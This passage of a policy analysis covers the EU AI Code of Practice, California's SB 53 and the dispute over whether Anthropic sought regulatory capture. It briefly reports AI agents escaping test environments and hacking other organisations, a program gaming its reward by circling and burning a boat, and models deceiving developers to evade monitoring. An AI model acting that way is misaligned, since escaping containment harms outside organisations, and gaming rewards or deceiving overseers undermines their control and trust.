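The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral AI and IBM also signed, although METR's index did not list either as having issued the safety framework it had promised at Seoul. If either develops a model with systemic risk, it now has to write a framework or satisfy the Act in another way. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

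Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties" and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", ITPro reported. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI said that part of the code promoted AI safety but that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Google signed but warned about unintended consequences of the Act.

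Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that companies that signed the Code could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that the companies had a choice, although Meta still has to comply with the Act.

Anthropic said it signed because the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, and it presented the required frameworks as the kind of baseline it had long supported. It also asked for flexibility, since companies were still working out how to assess some of the risks. As an example, it cited a recent change to the RSP that clarified which attackers the policy's level 3 security had to stop. Under the code, Anthropic could still make such a change, but it would have to explain it to the AI Office and keep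 protection against insiders and non-state hackers in its security goal.

A year earlier, Anthropic had objected to letting California judge the content of a developer's protocol before any harm occurred. The EU can do this. But Anthropic's signing the Code is weak evidence that it had changed its mind, because without signing it would have faced the same legal duties and found it harder to prove compliance.

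### Too weak or too demanding

People who believe industry diluted the code can point to its most important choice, which lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. The code could have required explicit numerical limits, which company frameworks typically lack, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A company can also release a model without outside testing if it searches for evaluators and finds none, though it must then account for the added uncertainty.

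The drafters could reply that the code also asks for more than companies had promised voluntarily. Signatories must show a regulator their reasoning, and their methods must often be "state of the art", which the code defines as going beyond the best practices developers already accept. Company practice is therefore a minimum for the law, as Holden Karnofsky had hoped in 2023, at least where the AI Office insists on the higher standard.

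This also makes the code burdensome. Meta's complaint has some basis, since Article 55 doesn't mention risk tiers, forecasts of future abilities or a search for outside evaluators. But the Act does require developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and any serious attempt to do so needs some method. The drafters also didn't invent the code's methods entirely on their own. In a survey of experts, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 98 percent considered outside audits before release technically feasible, and between 62 and 87 percent, depending on the type of risk, agreed they would be effective. The survey did not settle whether the benefits justify the cost.

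The drafters worried that the rules would reach too many companies. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold. Rules that suit Anthropic or Google could be excessive for a company whose model is far behind theirs.

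### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model directly, and require a developer to add safeguards or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose these fines for violating the Act, but not for violating the voluntary code alone.

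These powers would matter to the hypothetical Halvorsen AI, whose only serious test was to ask its model twenty questions about dangerous germs. Suppose Halvorsen signs the code and sets its first worrying tier at twenty correct answers, and its model gets eighteen. Halvorsen would have to explain to the AI Office why that is acceptable, and allow for the chance that a more skilful tester would have obtained the other two answers. If the explanation was poor, the Office could run its own tests on the model and demand changes. Under Anthropic's 2025 outline, Halvorsen would only have to publish the result.

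The code still does not require approval before release. Halvorsen could put the model on sale as soon as it submitted its report. If the AI Office considered Halvorsen to be acting in good faith, the company could send a shorter interim report first and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later.

Much depends on whether the Office has enough qualified people to find flaws in a long, plausible report. The chairs and vice-chairs wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and Christoph described the unit responsible for these models as small. In the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, officials said they would keep relying first on technical discussions with developers and use the new powers where those discussions were insufficient.

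The first serious test involves Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for information in October and was preparing formal investigations by December, though officially it was still assessing their replies.

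Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such tests. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. Yet Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may arise from a model's development, and signatories of the code have promised to manage risks throughout that period. The promise cannot extend the Act's scope, so if the models were still unreleased, the Commission would have to show that the Act applied to them before it could fine either company.

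## California's SB 53 and the legal duty to publish a framework, 2025

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a milder bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest AI developers to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it, but leaves the quality of the framework to the developer. California was the first state to pass a law specifically on the safety of the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

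### From whistleblowers to safety frameworks

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 with only two parts of SB 1047: protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The Senate passed this version 37 to 0 in May. Wiener was waiting for the working group that Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047. When the group recommended more transparency in June, he added duties to publish safety protocols and to report on each new model and on safety incidents.

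He did not bring back liability. "This is a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill," he told the Assembly's privacy committee on 16 July, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Anthropic's outline of a disclosure law, published nine days before the hearing, also left out liability.

The committee then made the bill stricter, with Wiener's agreement. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for that hearing, describes the changes. Developers would have to state their capability thresholds and tell the attorney general the first time a model reached one. From 2030, independent auditors would check each year whether a developer had followed its protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough for anyone to judge the company's safety practices. The committee compared developers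 without outside oversight to students who grade their own exams. It also limited the bill to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue, a figure it took from Anthropic's outline.

### Who removed the audits

The audit duty was gone by 5 September, when Wiener's last amendments appeared. The table compares the July committee's version with the law.

| Subject | July committee version | Law as signed |
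|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Updates to the law's scope | Attorney general, by regulation | Department of Technology recommends, and the legislature decides |
| Cyberattacks that count as a catastrophic risk | Any that a model conducts or assists | Only those a model conducts without meaningful human oversight |
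| Theft of a model's weights | Always a reportable incident | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
| Model reaches one of the developer's thresholds | Reportable the first time | Not reportable |
| Risks from models the company uses internally | Published assessments | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |

*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a second hearing on 11 September, says these amendments narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". It does not name who asked for the audits to be removed.

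The California Chamber of Commerce is the best-documented opponent of the audits. Its lobbyist, Ronak Daylami, told the July hearing that the Chamber was "heavily concerned" about them. She argued that nobody understands the technology better than its developers, and that a "cottage industry" of auditors would not make it safer. Governor Newsom had more power over the bill because he could veto it. In CalMatters' transcript of the September hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the last amendments came from negotiations with the administration and other interested parties.

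Anthropic gave technical assistance on the bill, and Wiener also held talks with the trade group TechNet, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. This doesn't show that Anthropic or TechNet asked Wiener to drop the audits. Wiener could not recall key details of the late changes when a reporter asked him in November, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

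The amendments also required developers below the revenue threshold to publish basic information about their most powerful models, and large developers to review their frameworks every year. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and the Senate approved the amended version by 29 to 8.

### What the law requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same compute threshold as in SB 1047. Its main duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

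The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. The definition therefore leaves out cyberattacks in which a hacker closely directs the model.

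A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches:

- national and international standards and the industry's best practices
- the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous abilities, and how it assesses them
- safeguards, and the review of those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- outside assessments of the risks and safeguards
- security for the weights of unreleased models
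- safety incidents
- the internal governance that makes staff carry out the framework
- risks from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight
- updates to the framework

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

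All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most kinds of incident count only once someone has been harmed. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

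Large developers must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

The law protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Anthropic's outline did not offer this protection. The law's protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

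The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. A large developer commits a violation if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes a materially false statement about its risks. A false statement is not a violation if it was reasonable and made in good faith. The fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that ignores its duties under the law does not face them.

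### Publishing a framework, following it and having a good one

SB 53 creates the first two of these duties but not the third. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) summarizes the central duty as a requirement to "write, implement, and comply with" a framework and publish it. The July version of the bill required developers only to write, implement and publish one, so the final text made the duty to follow it more explicit.

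Halvorsen AI, the hypothetical developer that tests its models with twenty questions about dangerous germs, earns $300 million a year. The July committee's version of the bill would have required it to publish a framework, but the enacted law does not, even if the company trains a model with more than 10^26 operations.

Suppose Halvorsen's revenue then doubles, so its framework has to cover every subject on the list. The framework says a model is dangerous if it answers all twenty test questions correctly. Halvorsen breaks the law if it keeps the framework private, or if it publishes the framework but skips the test. It complies if it runs the test, honestly reports that the model answered eighteen questions correctly, and releases the model. The attorney general could object to a missing subject but not to a badly chosen threshold.

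The legislature knew that disclosure would not be enough. It declared in SB 53's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the risks. SB 53 mentions due care only in these findings, which create no legal duty, whereas SB 1047 would have required reasonable care by law.

Halvorsen could also weaken its framework. After a material change, a developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so customers and reporters might learn of a weaker promise up to a month after the company adopted it. The law does not require the justification to be convincing or the new version to be at least as strict as the old one.

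### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. It wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other leading developers already followed, and gave its RSP and system cards as examples.

Anthropic also argued that SB 53 would create a level playing field. Without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to keep up with competitors. Wiener's office used the same phrase in a press release, which said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". The argument works well for disclosure, because a company can no longer gain an advantage by keeping its test results secret. It is weaker for safeguards, because a developer that spends months making a model safer still competes with developers that meet the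 less demanding commitments they set for themselves.

Anthropic wanted three improvements. It accepted the compute threshold as a starting point but warned that it might miss some powerful models. It thought developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology changed.

The last two would have partly reversed the September amendments. The July version of the bill would have required protocols "in specific detail" and let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. Anthropic did not ask for the audits to be restored.

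In other ways, SB 53 came close to what Anthropic had wanted SB 1047 to be. Before any harm occurs, the state can punish a developer for lacking or ignoring a framework or for making false statements, but not for having a poor framework. The deadline for most incident reports is 15 days, as Anthropic had requested, and contractors have no special protection. The law is stricter than Anthropic's 2025 outline because it requires incident reports, covers some cyberattacks, and gives developers no 30-day period to correct a violation before they face a fine.

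### How much of the RSP became law

The law requires documents that look like Anthropic's, but it does not require the commitments in them.

| Subject | RSP, 2023 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Describes abilities that put a model at level 3 | The developer describes its own thresholds |
| Timing of tests | After every fourfold increase in effective compute | No set interval |
| Security | At level 3, hackers and terrorist groups should be unlikely to steal the weights | The developer describes its security practices |
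| Inadequate safeguards | Pause training or delay release | The developer describes how it reviews safeguards before release, with no duty to stop |
| Changes to the document | Board approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Publication and a justification within 30 days |
| Outside enforcement | None | Fines for not publishing or not following the framework |

Anthropic's claim that the law would formalize existing practice is therefore right about publishing a framework and system cards. But Anthropic also wrote that the law would hold all covered models to "this standard", which suggests that the law requires more than it does. If every developer had to meet the RSP's standard, missing two questions out of twenty would not be enough to let Halvorsen release a model.

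Because developers must follow their frameworks, a voluntary promise can still become a legal duty. If a developer includes a promise to pause in the framework it publishes under SB 53, California can fine it for breaking that promise as long as the promise remains in the framework. The law places no such duty on a developer that never made the promise.

SB 53 also includes employee protections and mandatory accident reporting. The 2023 RSP could not protect employees if the company chose to ignore it, and it could not require competitors to report accidents.

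### Other developers and the trade groups

Anthropic was the only major AI developer on the committee's list of registered supporters and opponents. At the September hearing, the committee's vice-chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position, and he replied that he could not speak for them.

OpenAI objected to California's approach without naming SB 53, according to Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill*. It suggested that California accept voluntary federal testing or the EU's code of practice as proof of compliance, according to *It's Round 2 in California*. The law takes a small step in this direction by letting the Office of Emergency Services recognize federal rules that are equivalent or stricter. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* judged that OpenAI's complaints about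 stifled innovation looked even weaker after the audits were removed.

Gizmodo reported that Google and Meta belonged to trade groups that opposed the bill. After Newsom signed it, Meta called the law "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, in a statement quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose the bill unless Wiener changed it further. Their main complaint was that a company's size is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. They cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a highly capable model, and the working group, which had also cautioned against thresholds based on size. Newsom had made a similar point in his veto message.

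This is a fair objection, and the legislature partly accepted it by giving smaller frontier developers some duties. It also noted in its findings that such companies might need further legislation later. But the trade groups' remedy would bring more small companies under the full law, while another opponent, the Chamber of Progress, complained of the burden on start-ups, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the 2 September text. Wiener replied to Dixon that he did not want to give start-ups the same obligations as Google, Meta or OpenAI.

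The three groups also called a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. Under the law, the fine depends on the severity of the violation, so a company that publishes a document a few days late need not pay the maximum. For the smallest company subject to the law's main duties, the maximum is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

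### Critics who thought the law too light

People who had wanted a stronger law could cite the same figure. The San Francisco Public Press criticized the tenfold cut in the maximum fine and the weaker duty to report theft. The change on theft is particularly hard to defend because a criminal group that copies a model's weights may need months to do anything harmful with them, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report the theft until someone is hurt. The newspaper also complained that companies could redact trade secrets, but the July bill had already allowed that.

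The committee wrote in July that the bill's aims would "necessarily require third-party verification". In September it called the new enforcement "much more lenient" than SB 1047's, then approved the bill 12 to 1. Without auditors, the attorney general has to find another way to check whether a company has followed its framework.

Wiener's defence was partly political. He called the bill "very light touch" but thought it would still have an impact, and he had said in July that, after the 2024 veto, he needed the administration's support. He had weakened the vetoed bill without knowing what Newsom would accept. This time he negotiated with the administration, and the bill became law. The result doesn't show whether Newsom would also have signed it with the audits included.

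The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, put much of her trust in whistleblowers. She told the September hearing that dangerous actors would not identify themselves, but that good people inside the companies could now come forward. Her committee's analysis noted that the final bill had omitted outside auditors and the contractors whom developers hire to look for dangerous behaviour in their models.

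## The accusation of regulatory capture, from October 2025

On 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company "principally responsible" for a rush of state AI bills that he thought was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He believed Anthropic was frightening legislators into passing rules that its smaller rivals could not afford. In 2023, a commenter had used the term "regulatory capture" for almost the opposite worry, that AI companies would escape strict rules by writing mild ones for themselves.

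### The essay and the replies

Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had just published a talk he gave at a conference in Berkeley. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared people today to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds real creatures instead of a pile of clothes. He expected AI to go further than almost anyone predicted, and he was "deeply afraid" of it. As an example of the danger, he described a program that he and Dario Amodei had written about at OpenAI in 2016. It was supposed to win a boat race, but it learned to steer in circles and repeatedly set the boat on fire, because that scored more points than finishing.

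The essay contained little about law. Clark wanted AI companies to listen to people's worries, and he urged the public to "force us" to publish more about jobs, mental health and misbehaving models. He also wrote that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which gives Sacks's reading some support. Clark was sure that some crisis would come, but the only rules he asked for were disclosure rules, and he wanted them in place before it did.

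Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He replied publicly to Sacks that working with start-ups had convinced Anthropic that simple federal rules would help the whole industry, if the rules included a threshold to protect small companies. He compared disclosure to the labels on food and medicine. He feared that without it, there would be a harsher reaction later, like the one that had held back nuclear power.

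Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, sided with Sacks. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" using its influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". In a longer post, he asked how many people at AI safety organizations put the chance of catastrophe below 10 percent. He also imagined someone in 1997 studying whether Google's search method helped people make biological weapons, and stopping it.

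In *AI #138 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted both men at length and answered that almost nobody had raised such alarms about search engines, while people had worried about advanced AI long before it existed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, rejected Sacks's charge but accepted some of Krishnan's criticism. He agreed that AI safety groups had lobbied and had influenced the previous administration, and that some had relied too heavily on forecasts that advanced AI would arrive very soon.

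Amodei replied on 21 October. He wrote that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so it made "no sense" for the company to damage them. He added that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue and had proposed an early version of it. The argument about customers applies to start-ups that build products on Claude, but not to those that train their own models and compete with Anthropic, which could gain from having fewer competitors. The argument about the exemption is stronger, although Anthropic had suggested a revenue limit of around $100 million, which would have exempted fewer companies.

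Others who took sides had interests of their own. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", disclosed that his venture capital firm had invested in it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks. Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic and noted that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. According to Mowshowitz, Sacks had praised SB 53 a week earlier as a good candidate for a national framework, which is hard to reconcile with his description of the state bills as a frenzy.

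### What the theory requires

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and governments design and run it mainly for the industries' benefit. A few companies may each gain a great deal from a favourable rule, while millions of customers share the cost and barely notice it, so the companies lobby harder. Protection from new competitors is one of the most valuable favours a government can grant. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes, approved no new major carriers in 40 years, according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026).

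Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a related strategy in 1983, called raising rivals' costs. A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Suppose a large AI developer and a small one both charge $10 for the same amount of use. A new rule adds 10 cents to the large developer's costs and $1 to the small one's. If the small developer has to raise its price and the market price settles at $10.50, the large developer earns 40 cents more on each sale, and its total profit rises as long as it doesn't lose too many customers. The large developer can also benefit if the rule causes the small one to leave the market or never enter it.

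Stigler described a tendency, and his theory cannot show how any particular law came about. For Sacks's accusation to be right, three things would have to be true:

1. The rules cost Anthropic's rivals more than they cost Anthropic.
2. Anthropic shaped the rules.
3. The public gains little from them. Otherwise, Anthropic would simply be profiting from a good law.

### What the rules cost rivals

Sacks did not estimate the cost in his post. But a safety framework costs roughly the same to write whether a company has a thousand customers or a million, so the burden is relatively heavier for a smaller company. Suppose, to take an illustrative figure, that complying with SB 53 costs $10 million a year. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August 2026. At that level, Anthropic would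 pay less than 2 cents for every $100 it earned. Halvorsen AI, the hypothetical developer whose revenue grew to $600 million, would pay about $1.67 for every $100.

The exemption removes this burden from most start-ups. The *Washington Examiner* opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that a ten-person start-up could not staff a complex compliance program. That is probably true, but SB 53's main duties would not apply to such a start-up until its revenue exceeded $500 million. The companies with the best reason to complain are those growing past the limit. When Halvorsen's revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million, it takes on all of these duties at once. In the example, this would cost it about 2 percent of revenue, which is unlikely to ruin a company that can afford to train such large models.

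In August 2026, Amodei went further and wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down the leading companies and help smaller competitors. He said that SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt" companies below a certain size, and that Anthropic had objected to SB 1047's lower threshold. Both statements are overstated. SB 53 imposes a few duties on smaller developers of the most powerful models. Anthropic had accepted SB 1047's main threshold and asked for a higher one only for companies adapting another developer's model.

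The rivals that SB 53 fully covers are mostly companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI, which can easily afford to comply. Most of them resisted the law, though they should have welcomed it if it protected large developers. *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story* recounts with pleasure how OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, which many opponents had called a plot by big AI companies. The forum post *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* found that the leading American developers other than Anthropic wanted federal law to displace state laws even without an adequate federal replacement. This opposition is good evidence against a joint plan by the large developers, but weaker evidence about Anthropic alone, which could still gain from a law that matched its existing practice. That gain would be small, since Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already published similar frameworks.

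### Developers of open-weight models

The charge is more serious for open-weight models. In July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of their cost, and the Trump administration considered action against such models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies signed a letter, organized by Microsoft, defending open weights. Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

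Sacks said on a podcast that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". He argued that treating Chinese open models as stolen property would hurt American companies that build on them, such as Thinking Machines and Cursor, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026).

Amodei answered on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition but do nothing to stop criminals. He wanted compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with less capable ones exempt. He also wanted the government to stop Chinese companies from using the output of American models on an industrial scale to train their own. This restriction would benefit Anthropic commercially, whatever its value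 for national security.

A test with the same rules for everyone could still be much harder for an open model to pass. If a closed model gives dangerous help with biology, its developer can block those requests and watch for misuse. Amodei acknowledged that such safeguards are very difficult to apply to open models, and that nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Above a certain level of ability, a closed model might therefore pass a test that an open one would fail, and Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, would lose a cheap competitor.

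This is the most plausible way Anthropic's proposals could raise rivals' costs. But if open models are harder to make safe, the extra burden reflects a real danger, and people who want to prevent a catastrophe would want the same test. SB 53, the law Sacks complained about in October 2025, doesn't require any model to pass a test.

### Anthropic's influence and the public's benefit

Sacks's claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for the state bills is the weakest part of his case. Mowshowitz wrote that the company had nothing to do with their origin and would oppose most state AI bills.

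Anthropic influenced the text of the California bills, but in 2024 it mostly used that influence to remove duties from SB 1047, for its competitors as well as itself. A company trying to burden its rivals would hardly have asked California to drop the agency that would have supervised them. Those requests fit the older worry about companies escaping strict rules much better than they fit Sacks's theory.

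The third condition is harder to test because SB 53 was only two weeks old when Sacks attacked Anthropic. The law's critics thought it too light to do much good, but a lighter law would also be less useful as a barrier to Anthropic's competitors because it would require less of them. Stricter rules could do more for the public and also more harm to smaller competitors.

Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, accepted that large companies find it easier to comply with rules, but argued that this is a poor reason to have none. He compared AI rules to food safety rules, which probably favour restaurant chains, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and their customers are better off with the rules. The comparison helps to answer a general objection to regulation, but it applies less well to AI, where the cost of computing power already limits the number of leading developers.

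### Sincere belief and commercial benefit

Most of Anthropic's defenders in October 2025 argued that Clark meant what he wrote. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that nobody would publish an essay that sounds so strange to ordinary people without believing it. Albergotti (2025) wrote in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Sacks later conceded that Anthropic might have ideological motives, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group.

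Anthropic could benefit from regulation even if its concern about safety is sincere. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws closed their legal competitors. Anthropic could have both kinds of motive. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator whom Albergotti quoted, accepted that the company's employees were truly worried, but called its mission hypocritical because it profits from presenting safety as a problem while building the technology. Doescher (2026) argued in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that the company could not withstand more competition unless its revenue kept growing at an extraordinary pace.

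Sincere warnings can also be good for business. Newcomer and Dotan (2026), in *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark*, thought Anthropic's support for regulation helped it recruit the best researchers. Customers may also want a model that its developer considers dangerously powerful.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made this last complaint in April 2026 about a product launch, not legislation. News reports summarized it as "fear-based marketing". Anthropic had found that its Claude Mythos model could discover serious flaws in widely used software, and had given access only to selected organizations so they could fix the flaws first. Altman called this "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and will sell them a shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based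 marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026).

Altman had a competing product to sell, and his joke soon looked worse. Anthropic's warning may have been good advertising, but by August OpenAI, its main rival, had come to see the same kind of danger in its own work. Kahn reported that OpenAI had judged its unreleased Astra model to pose "critical" cybersecurity risks under its safety framework.

### The renewed charge of June 2026

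On 11 June 2026, Sacks reposted his accusation and added, "now look how many people are saying it". By then he was no longer the White House's AI adviser and was co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. Wider agreement was not new evidence, but Anthropic's position had changed. That week, it had called for binding rules that would ultimately let the government block dangerous models. In March, Sacks had accused the company of wanting a "permissioning regime" for models and chips, which described the new proposals much better than the disclosure rules Anthropic was asking for in October 2025. But the new proposals also exempted smaller companies.

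Meanwhile, the US government was restricting Anthropic's products. By late June, only about 100 named American companies and government agencies could use its latest models, and OpenAI's new models faced the same restrictions, according to Evans (2026). Evans found it funny that a company which had spent years asking for restrictions objected when they came. The episode shows that Anthropic had not captured the officials making these decisions, but it doesn't rule out a failed attempt.

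The argument continued in August, when Sacks warned that an AI regulator would become a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving-licence offices, which are notorious for their queues. He thought delays would handicap the United States against China. But a queue for the most advanced models would delay Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first. Amodei argued that stricter tests for the leading models would therefore help companies trying to catch up. That advantage would last only until they caught up, when they would face the same tests with fewer staff to handle them.

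### Political spending on both sides

In February 2026, Anthropic also announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards (Anthropic, 2026), and gave another $20 million in late July. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the first gift as money to back candidates. In July, Anthropic stated that both gifts were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate".

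That condition has a limited effect in practice. Public First Action also has political committees that support candidates, and if Anthropic pays for the group's educational work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. The group said it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and Anthropic had announced giving only $20 million of that.

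The opposing fund, Leading the Future, is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It had raised $125 million by February. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to CIO Insider's *Anthropic puts $20 million into a super PAC operation* (2026). *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI super PACs backed by figures from OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz wanted to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who promoted them.

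Their main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections, including $21.3 million for or against Bores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis of campaign records by The Intercept's Matt Sledge. Groups linked to Anthropic spent about $10 million to help elect him, according to Earle's *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026). Bores lost in June.

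Stigler's theory applies to Leading the Future as much as to Anthropic. An industry can also benefit from persuading a government not to regulate it, and the public may not notice the harm until something goes wrong. Krishnan, who accused safety groups of sneaking in laws, had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as the news report *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* pointed out. Neither that job nor Anthropic's revenue makes the arguments on either side wrong.

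By autumn, the fund was having less success. Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he did not plan to give it a second $25 million, and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). In November, most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including the general election candidate they had spent the most on, in South Carolina. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), though the losses alone don't show that voters had AI in mind.

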